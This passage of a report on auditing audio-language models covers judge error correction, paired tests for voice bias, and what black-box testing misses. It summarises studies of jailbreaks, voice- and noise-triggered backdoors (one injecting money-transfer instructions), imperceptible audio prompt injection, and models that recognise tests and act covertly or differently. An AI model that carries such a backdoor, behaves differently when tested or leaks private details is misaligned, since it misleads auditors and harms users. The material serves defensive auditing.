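The correction can raise the rate as well as lower it. With this judge, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. ARENA reports a raw rate of 75.4% for GPT-Audio, which the correction would raise to about 94%. This is not an estimate for GPT-Audio, because nobody knows whether Llama Guard 3 has these error rates on ARENA's cases. If its specificity were only 30%, the same raw rate would imply a true rate of 54%.

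To measure a judge's errors, people have to label a sample of answers, and the size of that sample limits how precise the correction can be. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

$$\frac{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2},$$

where $n$ is the number of test answers, $m_0$ the number of harmless answers that people labelled and $m_1$ the number of faults. With 1,000 test answers and 100 labelled examples of each kind, the corrected 6.7% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.9 points. The true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%.

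Most of that uncertainty comes from the judge's specificity, because nearly all the answers are harmless. Labelling 180 harmless examples and 20 faults, still 200 in all, would shrink the margin to about 4.9 points. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then using it to decide how to divide the remaining examples.

The formula assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes in the audit as in the labelled sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail when an auditor reuses one sample for several models. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same correction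 for both models gave the wrong ranking with high confidence.

A smaller difference can also mislead. Suppose two targets both have a true fault rate of 6.7%, but the judge's specificity is 95% on the first and 90% on the second, perhaps because the second writes longer warnings. The judge would flag 10% of the first target's answers and 14.7% of the second's. If the auditor applied the first target's correction to both, the second's estimated fault rate would be 12.9%, almost twice its true rate.

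A search also changes the mix of answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that attacks can produce distorted text unlike the harmful answers on which developers usually test judges, and that judges did only slightly better than chance on average under such conditions. The auditor should therefore draw a separate labelled sample for each target from the audit's final answers, and hide the judge's verdicts from the labellers.

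This also lets the auditor make a simpler estimate, without borrowing an error rate from another model or test. ARENA's final judge flagged about 392 of GPT-Audio's 520 objectives and passed about 120 whose text had cleared the guard. Suppose people labelled a random sample from each group and found real faults in 90% of the flagged answers and 10% of the others. The estimated number of faults would be $392 \times 0.9 + 120 \times 0.1 \approx 365$, or 70% of the objectives.

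## Which faults can black-box testing find?

Black-box testing is strongest on faults that an auditor can find by comparing two answers. If an assistant helps a speaker with one accent and refuses the same request in another accent, the auditor can show the fault from the two answers without seeing the model's weights, although the weights might explain it. The same applies when two answers should differ but don't, as when a child and an adult get the same instructions for changing a light bulb.

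The auditor decides what to vary and keeps everything else fixed.

| What varies | What stays the same | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Typed or spoken words | The wording | Safety or privacy rules that hold in text but not in speech |
| The voice | The words | Worse or stereotyped answers for some speakers |
| The background sound | The speaker and the words | Failure to notice a danger or a listener |
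| The match between voice and topic | The set of voices and passages | Judgments about the speaker that come from the topic |
| The language | The meaning | Protection that works in only some languages |
| The form of the answer | The recording | Bias that one kind of question hides |

### Typed and spoken words

The simplest comparison is to send a model the same request as text and as speech. Peng and colleagues did this with JALMBench, putting its 246 harmful requests to 12 models in both forms, with no attack added. GPT-4o rated each answer on a five-point scale of harm, and the researchers counted the top two ratings as compliance. On average, the models complied with 17.0% of the text requests and 21.5% of the spoken ones.

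LLaMA-Omni, which complied with 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones, accounts for 4.1 of the 4.5 points in that gap. Qwen2-Audio hardly changed (6.9% typed, 7.3% spoken). SpeechGPT and Spirit LM complied more often in text, which Peng and colleagues attribute to the models' weak performance on audio. An auditor can therefore infer little about a new model from an average over others.

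Models are sometimes less safe in text than in speech. When Wang and colleagues tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around a model's safety training, the models did worse in text because spoken attacks more often ended in a short refusal. With private data, some models did worse in speech. Gemini-3-Pro leaked structured details such as credentials in 23.9% of text cases and 77.7% of cases with clean recordings.

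*AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with more than 4,420 recordings for fairness, hallucination, safety, privacy, robustness to noise, and authentication, which means telling a genuine speaker from an impostor. The safety tests used 600 harmful requests. Half asked for help with illegal activities, and half were attempts to break the rules of a business, a financial service or a healthcare provider. With GPT-4o as judge, the five commercial models had defence scores of at least 97.6% in every category, while the open models' scores ranged from 51.4% to 99.9%.

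These scores are hard to interpret. Li and colleagues warn that open models often failed to recognise the audio, which may have inflated their results. The scores also varied by judge. In the business category, Qwen2-Audio scored 68.2% with GPT-4o as judge and 95.2% with Qwen3, while Gemini-2.5 Pro scored 99.8% and 82.6%. Each of these categories had 100 requests, so a simple percentage of requests would be a whole number. The scores may instead be average ratings out of five, in which case even a model that always complied would get 20%.

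In the privacy tests, the system prompt strongly affected how often models refused to reveal personal details. The researchers played the models 600 synthetic conversations containing details such as bank account numbers, then asked for those details. The models refused 30% of the time on average, and 64% with an instruction to protect privacy in the system prompt. Gemini-2.5 Flash's refusal rate rose from about 1% to 96%. An auditor who tested with such an instruction could easily miss a leak in a product that lacked it.

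If the developer allows it, an auditor can also send the same requests with a safeguard on and off and compare the results. Peng and colleagues tested five safeguards this way. With no safeguard, plain requests and eight kinds of attack succeeded 53.7% of the time on average. Llama Guard, used as an output filter, cut this to 35.7%. The best of three protective system prompts cut it to 34.1%, but reduced accuracy on ordinary quiz questions by up to 6.3%.

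Llama Guard cut compliance with plain requests from 21.5% to 0.4%, but the strongest attack still succeeded 81.0% of the time. Testing a filtered product only with plain requests would make the filter look far better than it is.

### One sentence in many voices

To find out whether a voice alone changes an answer, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, used recordings of 91 actors who had all read the same 12 sentences. They gave 12 models open-ended tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or reviewing the speaker as a job candidate. A language model then extracted the hobbies, occupations and other details from the answers. For two groups, their measure of bias works out as

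$$D = 100 \times \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \left|P_{\text{women}}(v)-P_{\text{men}}(v)\right|,$$

where $P(v)$ is the share of a group's extracted details that have the value $v$, such as "cooking". A score of 0 means the two groups got the same mix, and 100 means they had nothing in common.

The highest score was 46, for the hobbies that the open model DeSTA suggested. DeSTA recommended cooking and yoga more often to women, and hiking and martial arts more often to men. By Lin and colleagues' formula, a score of 46 means that about 54% of the groups' answer distributions overlap, although they write that the answers barely overlap at this level. The average across models was 14 for hobbies and 2 for reviews of job candidates. Refusal scores never exceeded 6.6, so an auditor who counted only refusals would have missed most of the bias.

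A difference in how a model responds to different voices is not always a fault. In a shopping task, DeSTA sent male voices to menswear more often, which some shops might want. Lin and colleagues treat any reliable difference as bias when the speaker's demographics are irrelevant to the task. An auditor has to decide which tasks meet that condition before seeing the results.

When Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues compared answers two accents at a time, those given to Eastern European voices won 31.6% of the comparisons and lost to every other accent. On respectfulness, 88% of comparisons were ties, so the models stayed polite while giving some speakers less helpful advice. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (2026) reports that one small model's replies scored 0.77 for relevance to the question with an Eastern European woman's voice and 0.65 with a man's voice in the same accent. Qwen3-Omni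 was the most stable model in that study.

Peng and colleagues conclude that accent has little effect on compliance with harmful requests, although their introduction says that non-American accents tend to increase it. Average compliance was 22.1% with the default American accent, 22.1% with a British one and 24.5% with an Indian one. Individual models changed much more, but their changes partly cancelled out in the average. With a British accent, compliance fell from 38.6% to 19.1% on SALMONN and rose from 27.2% to 39.8% on Spirit LM.

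Most of these tests use synthetic voices, so their results may not hold for real speakers. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) reports a check using cloned voices of three real speakers with American, British and Indian accents. The bias patterns closely matched those from ordinary synthetic speech. Three speakers are too few to settle the matter, but Lin and colleagues also found bias with human recordings.

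An auditor can also ask the model what it can tell about a speaker. Li and colleagues found that models refused only 9% of requests to infer attributes such as age and ethnicity, or 12% with the privacy prompt. GPT-4o Audio refused 6.7% without the prompt. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same model refused much more often than the others. The two teams tested different sets of attributes, so a refusal rate for one set may not hold for another.

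### A paired test with numbers

Suppose an auditor records 200 borderline medical questions in an American voice and again in an Eastern European one, and the target model refuses 40 in the American voice and 60 in the other, a difference of 10 percentage points. Because each question appears in both voices, the auditor can pair the results by question.

| | Eastern European voice refused | Eastern European voice answered |
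|---|---|---|
| American voice refused | 30 | 10 |
| American voice answered | 30 | 130 |

The 160 questions with matching outcomes don't affect the difference. It comes from the $b=30$ questions that the target refused only in the Eastern European voice and the $c=10$ that it refused only in the American one. With $n=200$ pairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

$$\frac{b-c}{n} \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n} = 10 \pm 6.0 \text{ points},$$

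or 4.0 to 16.0 points. Treating the recordings as two unrelated samples would give a wider interval, 1.6 to 18.4, because some questions draw more refusals than others in any voice. Pairing removes that variation.

This interval applies only to these two voices. One speaker might have a poor microphone or an unusually hesitant manner, and asking more questions would not separate those effects from the effect of accent. To compare accents, the auditor needs many speakers with each accent.

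Suppose 20 people with each accent read all 200 questions, and the average refusal rates are still 20% and 30%. Rates for individual speakers vary, with standard deviations of 9 points in the American group and 11 in the other. The standard error of the difference is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09^2}{20}+\frac{0.11^2}{20}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points},$$

and the 95% interval is about 3.6 to 16.4 points. Treating the 4,000 recordings in each group as independent would give 8.1 to 11.9, which is much too precise, because 200 recordings of one person provide only one example of that person's voice. Lin and colleagues therefore tested significance by randomly reassigning whole speakers between groups, not individual recordings.

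Emotion studies allow a similar calculation with real data. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) made synthetic recordings of the 520 AdvBench requests in a neutral tone and in five emotions at three strengths, keeping the speaker's characteristics fixed. At least three people had to agree on the emotion and its strength in each emotional clip. The open model MiniCPM-o-2.6 gave unsafe answers to 17 of the 520 neutral requests (3.27%) and 88 of the 520 strongly angry ones (16.92%).

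The paper doesn't report how many requests failed in both versions, but the number must be between 0 and 17. The margin of error is therefore between 3.0 and 3.7 points, and even the wider margin gives an interval of about 10.0 to 17.3 points around the 13.7-point difference. The researchers examined strength only for each model's worst emotion, which tends to exaggerate effects, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

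The most dangerous emotion varied between models. In Feng and colleagues' results, only five of the ten models were least safe when the emotion was of medium strength, although they conclude that most were. MiniCPM-o-2.6 was much less safe when the anger was strong. An auditor should therefore test several emotions at several strengths.

### Background sounds

Wang and colleagues tested requests that would be acceptable from an adult but called for more care when a child was audible nearby. GPT-4o-Audio answered directly in 97.5% of cases and never acknowledged the child. Gemini-3-Pro answered directly in 51.0% and warned or refused in 42.5%. The best text model, told in writing that a child was present, warned or refused in 99.5%.

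When other people could overhear a private conversation, Gemini-3-Pro warned the user or held back in 94.3% of cases, compared with 8.3% for GPT-4o-Audio. Gemini-3-Pro thus detected people who could overhear far more reliably than it detected children. A good result on one kind of background doesn't mean a model responds to its surroundings in general.

The background can also contain an instruction. In another test, a second voice made an unsafe request underneath a harmless one. Among the overlapping recordings that got unsafe answers, 46.8% to 77.8%, depending on the model, contained an unsafe request that the model had handled safely when it was played alone. The overlap probably caused these unsafe answers. The percentages are shares of the recordings that got unsafe answers, not of all overlapping recordings.

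An auditor can find other faults by pairing a recording with a false or impossible description. Li and colleagues used 320 clips to test whether models noticed such errors, and scored the answers from 0 to 10. With GPT-4o as judge, the models averaged 7.4 on violations of physical laws, such as a fire burning underwater, but only 5.2 when the audio and text contradicted each other. GPT-4o Audio scored 8.8 on the first and 3.9 on the second. An underwater fire may be easier to reject because a model can spot the problem from the text alone, whereas finding a contradiction between text and sound requires listening.

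### Voice and words together

Some vocal cues call for caution only with certain requests. A model can safely tell a person with slurred speech the time, but should not give them ordinary help with starting a car and driving away. Wang and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Pro warned or refused 76.1% of such impaired speakers, 39.5% of children and 16.3% of agitated speakers. When asked separately about the same recordings, most models recognised the cues, especially those involving children, much more often than they acted on them, so failure to recognise the cues doesn't fully explain the missing warnings and refusals.

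The words can also override the voice. For *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) wrote first-person passages about stereotypically masculine, neutral and feminine subjects, without stating the speaker's gender. They recorded each passage in a male and a female synthetic voice, in English, Spanish or Mandarin, for a total of 180 recordings. Two classifiers correctly identified the intended gender of every voice, so the male and female voices were distinguishable.

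The researchers then asked five models to name the speaker's gender in one word. The worst model was wrong 2% of the time when the topic matched the stereotype for the voice, and 90% of the time when it clashed. For example, it labelled a man talking about nurseries as a woman. An auditor who used only matching recordings would have concluded that this model recognised gender almost perfectly.

In all five models, each step from masculine to neutral to feminine content multiplied the odds of a "female" answer, by a factor of 1.7 to 24 depending on the model. At a factor of 24, a model that called 20% of male speakers female after a neutral passage would be expected to call about 86% of them female after a feminine one.

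### Language

When Peng and colleagues translated their harmful requests into nine languages, compliance changed much more than it had with accent. It fell in languages other than English, and the researchers suspect that the models had too little training data in those languages. The lower rate may therefore partly reflect poor comprehension, so an auditor needs to check how well the model recognizes speech in each language before calling it safer there.

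A model's bias can change with the language of the question, even when the recording stays the same. Wang and colleagues played models two speakers saying the same words in different voices, then asked the models to judge them. For some models, the direction of bias about competence reversed when the question was in Chinese instead of English. On criminality, GPT-4o-Audio avoided an unjustified preference in 38.5% of English cases and 65.5% of Chinese ones. Testing a multilingual product in only one language would therefore give an incomplete picture of its biases.

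### The form of the answer

The same model can look fair or unfair depending on the task the auditor gives it. Li and colleagues scored fairness from 0 to 1, where 1 means equal treatment of different groups. GPT-4o Audio scored 0.926 on questions about stereotypes but 0.264 when it made decisions about jobs, university places or loans. The researchers say they made the decision scenarios extreme, so the lower score may exaggerate how unfair the model is in ordinary use.

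Questions that ask a model to choose between people can also make random choices look like bias. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as fair only if the model expressed no preference between two equivalent speakers. On questions about competence in English, Gemini-3-Pro expressed no preference 69.3% of the time when text described the speakers' demographics, but 4.0% of the time when only their voices differed. A model that chose at random would also fail this test, so the researchers played each pair in both orders and checked whether the choices followed a stereotype.

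Refusal rates and the content of answers can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a change in voice makes a model safer, so an auditor should record both. In Feng and colleagues' tests, changing the voice from neutral to angry raised the share of requests that SALMONN 7B did not refuse from 82.7% to 91.3%, but lowered the share of unsafe answers from 34.2% to 22.3%.

Auditors need to test spoken answers separately. Liu and colleagues had the five models repeat each passage aloud and measured whether feminine subjects made the output voice sound more feminine. They found no such drift, with an average shift of −0.018 ± 0.020 on their combined index. But all five models spoke in a fixed voice, so they could hardly have failed this test, and passing it provides no evidence about whether a model judges speakers fairly. The bias appeared only when the researchers asked for the speaker's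 gender or for a summary that had to use "he" or "she".

Their measurements also wouldn't show whether a model sometimes imitates the user's voice. An auditor could test for this by holding the same conversation with many speakers and using an automatic speaker recogniser to compare each short segment of the reply with both the assigned voice and the user's. Averaging over a long answer could hide a few seconds of imitation. People should listen to any segment the recogniser flags.

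### Do the results hold for newer models?

Many of these figures describe models that developers have since replaced. The newest commercial systems in Feng and colleagues' study were Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash, and Peng and colleagues used GPT-4o-Audio and Gemini 2.0. Li and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues tested versions of Gemini 2.5. Wang and colleagues included Gemini 3 and Qwen3-Omni. None of these studies covers OpenAI's GPT-Live-1.

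The finding that a voice can change an answer holds across several generations, since different teams found it in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 with different tests. The size of the effect differs between models, and newer models aren't reliably better. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave unsafe answers to emotional speech slightly more often than Gemini 1.5 Flash, averaging 3.4% compared with 2.6% across the six emotional tones. Without a privacy prompt, Gemini-1.5 Pro refused about 12% of requests for private details, Gemini-2.5 Pro about 34% and Gemini-2.5 Flash about 1%. An auditor can replay the same recordings to a new model, but has to use the same prompts, settings and judge to tell whether the model has improved.

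## Which faults can black-box testing miss?

One bad answer proves that a fault exists, provided the auditor has kept the recording and people agree that the answer is bad, but no number of good answers can prove that the fault is absent. If an assistant has warned 3,000 children about the light bulb, the next child may still get instructions without the warning. The 3,000 answers limit how common the fault can be, but the limit depends on how the auditor chose the recordings.

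### What zero faults in 3,000 queries means

Suppose each query has the same probability $p$ of revealing a fault, and the results are independent. The probability that $n$ queries reveal nothing is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

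If an auditor runs n independent queries and sees no failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 clean queries, the bound is 0.1%. An assistant that passed this test and handles a million requests a day could therefore still fail 1,000 times a day.

The rule covers only the faults that the judge detects. If the judge detects 80% of faults, the bound rises to $3/(0.8 \times 3{,}000)$, or 0.125%.

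*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) starts from a trigger's frequency and reaches the same formula. If a trigger occurs with frequency $\varepsilon$, an auditor needs $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ randomly drawn queries to have at least a $1-\eta$ probability of encountering it. For 95%, that is again about three divided by the frequency. A fault in one of every 100,000 requests therefore requires about 300,000 queries. At half a minute and 2.5 cents per query, with 25 sessions running at once, the test would take 100 hours and cost $7,500. For a fault in one of every ten million requests, it would take more than a year and cost $750,000.

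The bound holds only for the kind of input the auditor sampled. Suppose 5% of an assistant's users are children, and the auditor draws 3,000 recordings at random from a realistic mix. About 150 will contain a child's voice, so the bound for children alone is 2%. If all 3,000 speakers are adults, the test gives no bound on how often the assistant fails children. The same is true for telephone lines, noisy kitchens and languages that the sample left out.

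Srivastava's example of this gap is a self-driving car that its makers test with very little snow and that a customer then drives in a snowy region. In his model, a trigger appears in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test inputs and a larger fraction $\delta$ of real ones. Imagine two systems that behave identically except on the trigger, where one is always safe and the other always fails. After $m$ random test queries, any estimate of the real failure rate will be wrong, on average over the two systems, by at least

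$$\frac{\delta}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

If the trigger appears in one in 100,000 test inputs but 5% of real ones, 3,000 queries leave an average error of at least 1.2 percentage points. No statistical method can do better, because the answers usually contain no information about which system the auditor has. With 300,000 queries, this lower bound falls to 0.06 points. Testing a few hundred recordings made in the right conditions would help much more, but the auditor has to know what those are.

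### When 3,000 clips are only ten trials

Audio tests easily break the assumption of independence. Suppose an auditor makes 3,000 clips by having ten synthetic voices each read the same 300 questions. If a fault depends on the question, the test has only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%. If it depends on the voice, there are only ten and the bound is about 26%, so a quarter of all voices could trigger the fault and the test might still miss it. The 26% bound also assumes that the ten voices are a random sample of users' voices, but voices from one speech synthesizer are not.

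Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) give a real example of such clustering in *You Are the Trigger*. They studied a planted fault that one person's voice was meant to set off, and counted how often other people set it off by accident. In one test, they used 20 clips from each of 16 speakers with the same accent as that person. The fault appeared 22 times, all with the same two speakers.

An auditor who picked three of the 16 speakers at random and played all 60 of their clips would miss both speakers affected by the fault 65% of the time. Treating the 60 clips as independent would put the chance of missing the fault at 1.4%.

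The rule of three does not apply to a search like ARENA's either, because each attempt depends on earlier answers. An unsuccessful search shows only that any fault is hard to find by that method.

### Faults that wait for a particular sound

A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. A supplier, an insider or someone who tampers with the training data could plant one without the developer knowing. Researchers have planted backdoors in open speech models, and their measurements give some idea of what an auditor would notice.

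Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, tested whether features of a recording could act as triggers in three open audio-language models. A compromised model was supposed to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Background noise and altered speaking speed worked more than 90% of the time on average, according to the paper's abstract, although its introduction gives 88.7% for noise. Changes in volume had little effect. The training loss, a measure of error that developers watch while a model learns, was nearly the same as in clean training, so a developer who relied on it would probably not have noticed the problem.

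An audit that uses only clean recordings at normal speed is unlikely to find such a backdoor. But because the trigger is an ordinary sound condition, an auditor may find it by replaying the same harmful requests faster, slower and over several kinds of noise, and checking whether the model stops refusing. Lin and colleagues also used accent and emotion as triggers, so the paired tests that reveal unfair treatment of speakers can also reveal some backdoors.

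Krčo and colleagues chose a trigger that is much harder to come across. It is the natural voice of one named person, with nothing added to the recording. Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. The compromised model was supposed to replace anything she said with a fixed phrase and process everyone else's speech normally. They tested two speech recognisers of the kind used in cascades, Whisper-medium and Parakeet, and two sizes of the audio-language model Qwen2.5-Omni.

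The table gives averages over three training runs. FLEURS is a public collection of recordings of people reading sentences aloud. The word error rate is the share of words a model transcribes incorrectly.

| Model | Target's clips that set off the fault | Other speakers' clips that did | FLEURS clips that did | Word error rate on FLEURS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 6.69%, 13.24% |
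| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 9.2%, 10.29% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.12% | 5.87%, 30.92% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.46% | 9.90%, 26.32% |

Suppose a product has ten million users and the auditor tests 1,000 voices drawn at random from them. The chance that a given person is in the sample is

$$\frac{1{,}000}{10{,}000{,}000} = \frac{1}{10{,}000},$$

so on average only one audit in 10,000 would include the trigger. For a 95% chance of including it, the auditor would need to test 9.5 million people.

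Random sampling is a poor way to look for this fault, but an auditor can also guess the target. Krčo and colleagues suggest that an attacker might choose a chief executive, a politician or a journalist. With permission, an auditor could play the model several recordings of each of the most likely targets. One clip per person would not be enough, because the model may not react to every clip of its target. Whisper-medium reacted to 90.2% of Dench's clips, but to only 53.2% when they were limited to the frequency range of a telephone line. For four other target speakers, it reacted to between 49.9% and 67.7% of clips.

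### Signs that a backdoor leaves

The sampling calculation assumes that the model behaves perfectly for everyone except the target, but some of the compromised models did not. Both versions of Qwen2.5-Omni produced the planted phrase for about a fifth to a quarter of FLEURS clips, so an auditor who ran that benchmark would almost certainly have noticed it.

Whisper-medium's 1.7% is less clear-cut. The standard deviation over its three training runs was 2.9 points, which would result if one run had a false activation rate of 5% and the other two had none. In that case, an auditor would probably have found the fault in the 5% version after testing a few dozen different voices, while the other two might have passed a much larger test.

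Damage to ordinary transcription is another clue. Whisper-medium's word error rate nearly doubled on FLEURS and rose from 12.48% to 16.21% on VoxPopuli, a collection of European Parliament recordings. An auditor with a clean copy of the model could compare the two and ask the developer to explain the difference. Without a clean copy, the compromised model might just look like a mediocre speech recogniser. Harmless retraining can also reduce accuracy, so a drop is only a reason to investigate.

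Parakeet changed much less. Its error rate rose by about one percentage point on FLEURS and 1.6 points on VoxPopuli, which few auditors would find suspicious. But it produced the planted phrase for 0.11% of VoxPopuli clips. At that rate, an auditor who checked every transcript from 3,000 similar clips would find about three examples, assuming the clips were independent.

A fixed phrase is also unusually easy to spot. In another experiment, the compromised Whisper-medium added or removed a "not" in the target's sentences. It made the intended change in 35.0% of the clips where one was possible. Each altered sentence would look normal to a judge reading only the transcript, so the auditor would have to compare it with the spoken words. But this backdoor did more damage elsewhere, raising the error rate on FLEURS to 19.7%.

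In a third experiment, the speech model added an instruction to transfer money and passed the transcript to a text model acting as an assistant in a simulated bank. The assistant made the transfer in 47.9% to 94.8% of the cases where it received the instruction, depending on the pair of models. An auditor who tested the assistant by typing to it would have missed this fault, because it began in the speech model.

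There is some evidence that black-box methods can detect a trigger when it appears. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) asked compromised text classifiers to give a short reason for each label and measured how closely the reason matched the words of the input. When a trigger had determined the label, the match was often poor, and this test outperformed every other detector they compared. Attackers who also manipulated the explanations could still evade it, even after Liu and Zou added further checks. The method also needs an input that contains the trigger, so it would be more useful for monitoring a released product than for an audit in which the trigger never comes up. It has not yet been shown to work on audio.

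### Backdoors that no practical search can find

An auditor needs luck or a good guess to find a backdoor triggered by one person's voice. Cryptographers have shown that some backdoors can't be found even that way.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly. They prove that a bank with query access cannot feasibly find even one input on which the compromised model and the original differ.

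The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Finding a trigger without the key would be as hard as forging a signature. If the bank obtained a few altered applications, it could show that the backdoor exists, but it still could not produce another altered application.

The theorem is about classifiers, and neither of the audio studies used a cryptographic trigger. A natural voice could not be as secret a trigger, because people who sound similar sometimes set off the fault by accident.

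Srivastava also considers auditors who choose each query after seeing the previous answers. If the triggers follow no pattern, earlier answers don't help the auditor choose the next query, and every query has the same small chance of finding a trigger. Srivastava shows that such triggers would also be rare in real use, which makes missing them less alarming. If one in 100,000 inputs is a trigger, his formula guarantees an error of only about 0.0002 percentage points after 3,000 queries. The larger danger is that someone knows the triggers and uses them on purpose. For that case, Srivastava gives a cryptographic result similar to that of Goldwasser and colleagues.

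Even the weights may not reveal a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe backdoors in two simple kinds of model that an inspector could not feasibly detect, even with the full model and its training data. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends this kind of result to some deep networks, in which the first layer is fixed, random and much narrower than the input, and the later layers roughly preserve distances. Whoever trains such a network can secretly know how to change any input a great deal while barely changing the output.

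The weights of the compromised and honest networks are so similar statistically that no test can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The honest networks also contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output, but nobody knows where they are. Bogdanov and colleagues note that an exhaustive search would find these pairs, but the search would take far too long to carry out. Their proof does not cover ordinary audio-language models, whose first layers normally change during training.

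A random sample of inputs is unlikely to reveal the audio backdoors that researchers have tested, but an auditor could still find them. Cryptographic backdoors are infeasible to find from a model's outputs. An auditor who finds nothing cannot tell which kind of backdoor, if any, the model contains.

### Faults that depend on access to the weights

Some faults appear only with recordings that a black-box auditor could send but would be unlikely to find by trial and error. For example, in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used access to model parameters to alter recordings in ways that changed the behaviour of 13 audio-language models, with average success rates of 79% to 96%.

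Other faults appear only after someone trains the model further. A model might refuse to identify speakers throughout an audit, then start naming them after a business fine-tunes it on its own customer calls. Casper and colleagues call such abilities dormant and recommend looking for them by fine-tuning the model. Sometimes a different prompt is enough to reveal them, as when the Princeton researchers got GPT-4o to name public figures that OpenAI had trained it not to identify.

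If no prompt brings out an ability, an auditor cannot tell from outputs what further training would do until someone has done that training. Two models could give the same answer to every possible query and still develop differently when fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes the weights and different weights can produce the same outputs.

Krčo and colleagues cite work on text models in which fine-tuning itself triggered a backdoor. Their own results show that fine-tuning can also remove one. When they trained the compromised Whisper-medium further on clean speech, the rate at which it reacted to two target voices fell from 55.4% and 66.4% to 2.3% or less. For the 3B version of Qwen2.5-Omni, further training on VoxPopuli reduced the average rate for the same two voices only from about 46% to 32%. An audit of the original model therefore does not show whether a customer's fine-tuned version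 is safer or more dangerous.

A dormant ability that no prompt brings out matters more if the developer plans to publish the weights or let customers fine-tune the model, because somebody will eventually do the training that the auditor could not. It is much less of a concern if customers can only query a fixed version.

### Models that recognise a test

An audit also assumes that the target treats the auditor like any other user. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can tell tests from real use. Twelve models classified 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best.

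The researchers asked the question directly, so they treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. They also caution that their real conversations came from public collections, which may not match any developer's traffic.

Models rarely mention that they are in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open text models. A simple formula applied to their internal signals could distinguish test questions from real chats fairly well, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer of every model. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. The test questions and chats also differed in subject and style, so the formula may have picked up some of those differences instead. Still, an auditor cannot take a model's silence as evidence that it has not recognised the test.

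It is less clear how often recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews conflicting experiments. In one, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five models' compliance differed by more than 1% when the setting changed.

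The problem could also make safety training look more effective than it is. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI that reduced covert behaviour in tests but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the improvement may have come from models recognising the tests. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable.

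All of this evidence comes from text, and no published study appears to have measured test awareness in an audio-language model. The closest work is *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), which tests whether such models can hear the flaws in synthetic speech. It is meant to identify models fit to judge voice systems. But the ability to hear these flaws could also help a target model recognise an audit, because most of the audio tests described so far use synthetic voices and few real customers do.

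An auditor could test for this effect by having real people record some of the test requests in ordinary rooms. If the target fails more often with the real recordings, the synthetic voices may have made it look safer. Equal failure rates would suggest that the voices aren't the problem, but the target could still detect the test from the wording of the requests.

Black-box testing can miss a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. Outputs could reveal this fault if test queries matched real use in every respect, because the model would have no basis for treating the two differently. Before release, though, the auditor has no real conversations to copy. If the model identifies every artificial query as a test, sending more of them will not help.

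### Developers who treat the auditor differently

A developer knows which account belongs to the auditor, so it can identify tests without examining their content. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the test cases can change a model's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. For example, an assistant trained to warn children about light bulbs could still tell them how to change a fuse. An auditor can expose this by keeping some cases secret and comparing their results with those for cases the developer has seen.

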